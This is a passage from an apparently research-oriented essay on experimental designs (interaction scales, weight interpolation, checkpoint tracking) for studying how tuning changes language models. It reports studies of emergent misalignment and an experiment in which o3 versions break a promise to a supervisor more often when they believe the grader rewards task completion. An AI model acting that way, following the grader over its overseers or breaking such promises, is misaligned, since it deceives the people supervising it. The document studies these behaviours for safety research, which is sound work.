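| Both changes | 0 | 50.0% | 4 | 98.2% |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **+28 points** | **0** | **−28 points** |

When measured in probabilities, the same two changes seem to reinforce each other if the base model rarely picks the token and to interfere with each other if it picks the token half the time. Refusal rates, accuracy and the share of top tokens all have this problem, including Zhou's 22.3 and 51.3 percent. The difference between two logits is arguably a more natural scale, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. It is still good practice to report an interaction on more than one scale. Rescaling can remove any interaction except one where the effect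 changes direction, so that the late change helps with one set of early layers and hurts with the other.

### Why adding up doesn't prove separate parts

If an interaction is absent on a sensible scale, it seems to follow that the two changes belong to separate mechanisms. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, a comment on Sternberg's work, shows that it doesn't. Separate parts can produce effects that add up, but so can a single part. Let $F$ and $G$ be two factors that both feed into one quantity:

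$$E = uF + vG$$

If the measured result is proportional to $E$, the effects of $F$ and $G$ add exactly, even though there is only one process. Henson applies this to Dehaene's number task, where the additive reaction times alone are compatible with a single process. The evidence for separate stages comes from the brain recordings, because they provide more than one measurement.

Similarly, a model could have one internal score for "refuse this" that tuning raises a little in the early layers and a little in the late ones. Swapping the layers would then give an interaction of zero, even though there is only one refusal mechanism. OpenMath2's result still shows that the late change works without the tuned early layers, which is what matters for moving that change to the base model, but it doesn't show that the late layers contain a math module of their own.

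Henson's solution is to take at least two measurements and look for patterns that one process can't produce. Suppose a base model refuses 5 percent of questions about weapons and 5 percent about medicine (invented figures). After safety training, it refuses 80 percent of the weapons questions and 30 percent of the medical ones. After further training on medical conversations, it refuses 85 percent and 10 percent. If a single level of caution controlled both rates, the last step couldn't raise one and lower the other, so at least two things must have changed. This argument works on any scale because it uses only the direction of each change.

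It doesn't reveal where those two things are. Henson points out that a region can show such a pattern merely because it receives input from regions that differ, and a model's late layers always receive input from its early ones. Unlike Henson, researchers studying a model can measure every layer and look for the first one where the pattern appears.

If one factor affected only one measurement and a second factor affected only the other, that would also count against a single process. Loos and Eberle found that the cache controls whether a model answers in German, and that the weights that generate the answer control whether it can extract records. However, they trained a separate copy of the model for each behavior, so their results don't show this pattern within a single network. Training one copy on both behaviors and exchanging its cache with the original model's would test for it.

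## Parametric designs that vary the amount of tuning

The factorial designs so far switch each change on or off. A parametric design varies how much tuning a model has had and measures its behavior and internals at each amount, much as imaging researchers varied how long they showed words, from 150 to 750 milliseconds. The intermediate measurements can reveal changes that a comparison of the two endpoints would miss. If a model refuses 20 percent of harmful requests before tuning and 80 percent afterward, refusals may have risen steadily, jumped at one point, or fallen first and risen later.

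Under pure insertion, one component should grow with the amount of tuning while the rest of the model stays fixed, so the difference from the base model should get larger but keep the same direction. If tuning reorganizes the model, we would expect thresholds, reversals and changes of direction. Neither pattern is decisive. For example, the difference would also change direction partway through training that inserts two components one after the other.

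### Why a smooth curve doesn't prove insertion

The most direct way to vary the amount of tuning is to multiply the weight difference by a factor $\alpha$ and add the result to the base:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the tuned model.

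In the two-layer model with $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, where tuning adds 1 to each layer, the output is

$$(2+\alpha)(3+\alpha) = 6 + 5\alpha + \alpha^2$$

The last term is the interaction between the two changes. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the output is 8.75, while a straight line from 6 to 12 would pass through 9. Three measurements are therefore enough to detect the interaction without building any hybrids.

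However, a bend isn't evidence against pure insertion, and a straight line isn't evidence for it. Here are two other ways for tuning to raise the output from 6 to 12:

| $\alpha$ | Tuning adds a new part | Tuning changes how the second layer reads the old part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |

In pure insertion, the first layer learns to write a 3 in an unused place and the second learns to multiply it by 2, so the new part contributes 6 at full strength. At half strength these values become 1.5 and 1, so it contributes only 1.5. Reorganization changes the readout by raising the second layer's multiplier from 2 to 4, so the multiplier is 3 at half strength. In this example, the output follows a curve under pure insertion and a straight line under reorganization. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure the old part separately at each value of $\alpha$.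 Its contribution stays at 6 under pure insertion and rises from 6 to 12 under reorganization.

Thresholds are also ambiguous. Suppose a math problem takes 20 correct steps, and tuning raises the chance of getting each step right from 80 to 90 to 99 percent. The chance of a correct answer then goes from 1 to 12 to 82 percent, which looks like a sudden jump. Barez and colleagues note that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. A real jump in behavior can also come from components that changed gradually. In controlled experiments, many attention heads developed gradually and together produced a sharp transition.

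### Mixing the weights of two models

Interpolation is useful only if the mixtures are working models. Researchers check this by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and looking for a loss barrier, a stretch where the model's prediction error rises. *BUMP* (2026) gives the standard definition for two models with about the same loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(\alpha)\big) - \tfrac12\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{base}}) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{tuned}})\big]$$

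If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected. Lin and colleagues suspected that this property explained why their transfers of weight differences succeeded.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) measured the loss on Wikipedia text while mixing the layers of base and tuned models. In four pairs from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss changed steadily between the tuned model and the base. In Llama 3.2 1B, it rose by about 2.7 nats from the tuned model to the base, which makes the correct token about 15 times less likely on average. Mixing in only the base model's last layer raised the loss by about as much, while most of the middle layers had little effect. For two Qwen models that had continued pretraining on code or math, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats.

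Barez and colleagues treat a barrier as evidence that two models work differently, but a barrier can also arise just because their neurons are in different orders. A network's neurons have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. When Wang did this to one block of a small Qwen model, the similarity between its weights and the tuned version's dropped from 1.000 to 0.002, although the block still computed the same function. Averaging shuffled and unshuffled weights would mix unrelated neurons. *BUMP* cites work that removed the barrier between separately trained networks by putting their neurons in matching order. Neuron order is unlikely to explain a barrier between a base model and its tuned version, because their neurons usually still correspond.

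The absence of a barrier doesn't show that two models use the same mechanism. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared models trained with evolution strategies and with a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two methods changed the weights in geometrically different ways, but mixtures of the resulting models had accuracy close to or above a straight line between the endpoints. The test covered only three mixtures, so it could have missed a narrow dip. A flat loss on Wikipedia text is also very weak evidence about refusals, which could change abruptly without affecting how well the model predicts that text.

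Behavior can have a threshold along such a line. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) interpolated between a model that answers directly ($\alpha = 0$) and one that reasons at length ($\alpha = 1$), both already tuned. For the models with 30 billion weights, most of the improvement on a 2024 math competition came between $\alpha = 0.60$ and $0.63$. On the harder 2025 competition it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on the hardest test significant improvement began only around 0.69. We would expect this order if harder problems need more correct steps, as in the 20-step example. But the first rise is so steep that the interpolated model may also be switching from one way of answering to another. *OckBench* (2025) chose $\alpha = 0.6$ for a smaller Qwen pair on the grounds that interpolation passes through three distinct stages and stable reasoning starts around that value.

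*The Thinking Spectrum* hypothesizes that such mixtures approximate the checkpoints training would pass through between the two models. But training can follow a curved path, so a mixture halfway along the straight line may not match any model that existed during training. Its behavior then shows the effect of half the weight difference, which isn't necessarily how the model behaved halfway through training.

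### More examples and larger differences

In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used values of $\alpha$ above 1. They started from the supervised fine-tuned model, not the base model, so the difference contained only preference training. Applying 1.1 to 1.5 times this difference raised the benchmark scores of all twelve released models they tested, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

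They also varied the number of training examples. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge preferred to GPT-4's, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The starting model scored 8.7%.

| Share of the preference data | After training | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

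The middle column rises steadily, but the extrapolated scores range from 14.7 to 21.3, and the copy trained on 20 percent of the data does best. If more data only moved the model further along the same line from the starting model, extrapolating each copy by its best factor should produce about the same score. Zheng and colleagues take this spread as evidence that the amount of data affects the quality of the direction. Some of the variation may also come from chance differences between training runs, or from how they searched for the best factor.

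Extrapolation amplifies everything in the difference, including side effects. The copy trained on 20 percent of the data gained 14.2 points from extrapolation without the correction for length and 8.4 points with it, so much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

### Following a model through training

Saved checkpoints show the path that training took. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight over the course of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math. For more than 70 percent of the weights, the line explained over 70 percent of the variation ($R^2 > 0.7$). For supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the typical figure was about 40 percent. The log-probabilities of tokens also changed nearly linearly during reinforcement learning.

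A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. If a quantity grew purely with the square of training time, with no linear part at all, a straight line would still explain 94 percent of its variation. The researchers' direct measurement of the quadratic term is more convincing. If a layer's weights and its input both change linearly with the step number $t$, its output is

$$(W_0 + t\,\Delta W)(x_0 + t\,\Delta x) = W_0x_0 + t\,(\Delta W\,x_0 + W_0\,\Delta x) + t^2\,\Delta W\,\Delta x$$

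The last term is the interaction between the change in the weights and the change in the input. It was negligible in the layer examined.

This result supports subtraction less than it appears to, because most of the change in the layer's output came from $W_0\,\Delta x$, the original weights applied to a changed input. The same kind of term invalidates Donders's subtraction when an old component takes longer in the new task. A model can therefore change almost linearly, with hardly any interaction inside a layer, while the old layers' contributions keep changing.

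The straight lines also predict later training only up to a point. Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the weight change from the first 300 steps, and accuracy on a math competition peaked at the equivalent of about step 900 ($\alpha = 3$), then fell. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extended a single direction from the first 75 steps up to step 500 and compared the extrapolated weights with those that training actually reached. At step 500, the extrapolated weight change was 2.7 times as long as the real one, and the cosine similarity between the two had fallen from 0.72 to 0.35, an angle of about 70 degrees. A good test score therefore doesn't show that an extrapolated model resembles the one that further training would have produced.

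### Changing the strength of the penalty

The penalty for leaving the reference model offers another way to control the amount of tuning. In the earlier example of a reference model that refuses 20 percent of the time and earns a reward of 2 for refusing, the best possible model has the following refusal rates:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Refusal rate | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 0.5 |
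| 2 | 40% | 1 |
| 1 | 65% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 4 |

The log-odds rise by $2/\beta$, which is linear in $1/\beta$. This follows from the reward equation, which describes only a model's outputs. A smooth response to the penalty would therefore be a useful check that training works as the theory assumes, but it would not test pure insertion.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) intervenes closer to the mechanism by penalizing selected internal features during fine-tuning. The aim is to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training on bad examples. The misalignment rate bent sharply between 10 and 13 penalized features. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned with longer training. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the amount of training, and an experiment that varied only the penalty or only the training would not show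 this.

### Does emergent misalignment appear suddenly?

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. They used a very small adapter, a set of added weights that can change the model along only one direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with a Qwen model of 14 billion weights and risky financial advice. To find turning points in training, they compared the adapter's weights $v_t$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and later:

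$$\cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big)$$

The value is −1 if training continues in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. The spike was also absent when they trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. Their evidence against a link has a weakness, because the spike comes from the small adapter and the misalignment scores they compare it with come from a larger one.

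The same experiment shows how easily the training data can distort such a curve. At first, training on just 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid improvement largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked emergent misalignment during the training of 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model to write insecure code and another, as a matched control, to write secure code, and measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the two at each stage. Two of the 12 models showed it in both training runs, and five showed it in at least one. In the seven runs that showed it, the model had learned on average 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In one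 run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40, and alignment worsened sharply afterward.

Training on reckless medical advice gave a different result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to bad medical advice being much closer than insecure code to the harm their test measures. The apparent timing also depends on sample size. "Without significant misalignment" means they detected no difference, so a steady rise would seem to start late if its first part were too small to detect.

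Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, broke the behavioral change into parts. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total shift in that work and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Subtracting the original model from the finished one would therefore mostly capture style, whereas a series of checkpoints can show that alignment changes later than style.

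Whether a transition looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) plotted misalignment against training loss and in most cases found a gradual, logarithmic rise as the loss fell. The loss sometimes dropped very quickly, so a change that is gradual when plotted against loss can look abrupt when plotted against training steps.

Schreiber and Goldstein also varied the learning rate, because OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o. At 3 percent of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7 percent of its performance on insecure code but lost 76.5 percent of its misalignment. Separate components could produce the two behaviors, but so could a single component if the coding score reaches its ceiling at a low strength and misalignment keeps growing beyond it.

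### Crossing training time with beliefs about the grader

As long as the grader in reinforcement learning rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

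They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

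| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This design varies both the amount of reinforcement learning, a parametric factor, and the belief about the grader, a factorial one. Testing both beliefs in only the late version would show that it follows the grader, but not that this tendency grew during training. Comparing the two versions under only one belief would give opposite answers depending on the belief, since the late version breaks promises 47 points more often under the first and 15 points less often under the second. The interaction is 62 points, and rescaling the measure cannot remove it because the effect of training changes direction.

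Two stages are too few to show the shape of the increase, so Højmark and colleagues used four to study a less serious question, whether the model follows the grader's preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested three style choices, six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and both directions of disagreement, which required 36 fine-tuned copies for each stage. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preference increased over the run, although the increase was clear on some tests and the evidence was mixed on others.

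The late version is not only trained for longer than the early one but also more capable, so it may learn more from the documents. The pairings without the grader are a useful control for this. If the model had become better at absorbing any authority's preferences, the effects in those pairings should have changed too, but they stayed flat or changed relatively little. Højmark and colleagues also examined other explanations, such as longer reasoning that gives the model more chances to recall the documents, and found none that accounted for the increase.

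All four stages come from a single run, so the kind of training stays broadly the same, unlike in the Tulu series, where each checkpoint adds a new method. But a developer who wants to know what the reward contributed needs to vary it separately. The developer could continue training several copies from the same early checkpoint, for the same number of steps and on the same tasks, but with different graders. If reliance on the grader grows at the same rate in every copy, the particular grader isn't the cause. If it grows faster in some copies, the developer has found something about the reward that could be changed.
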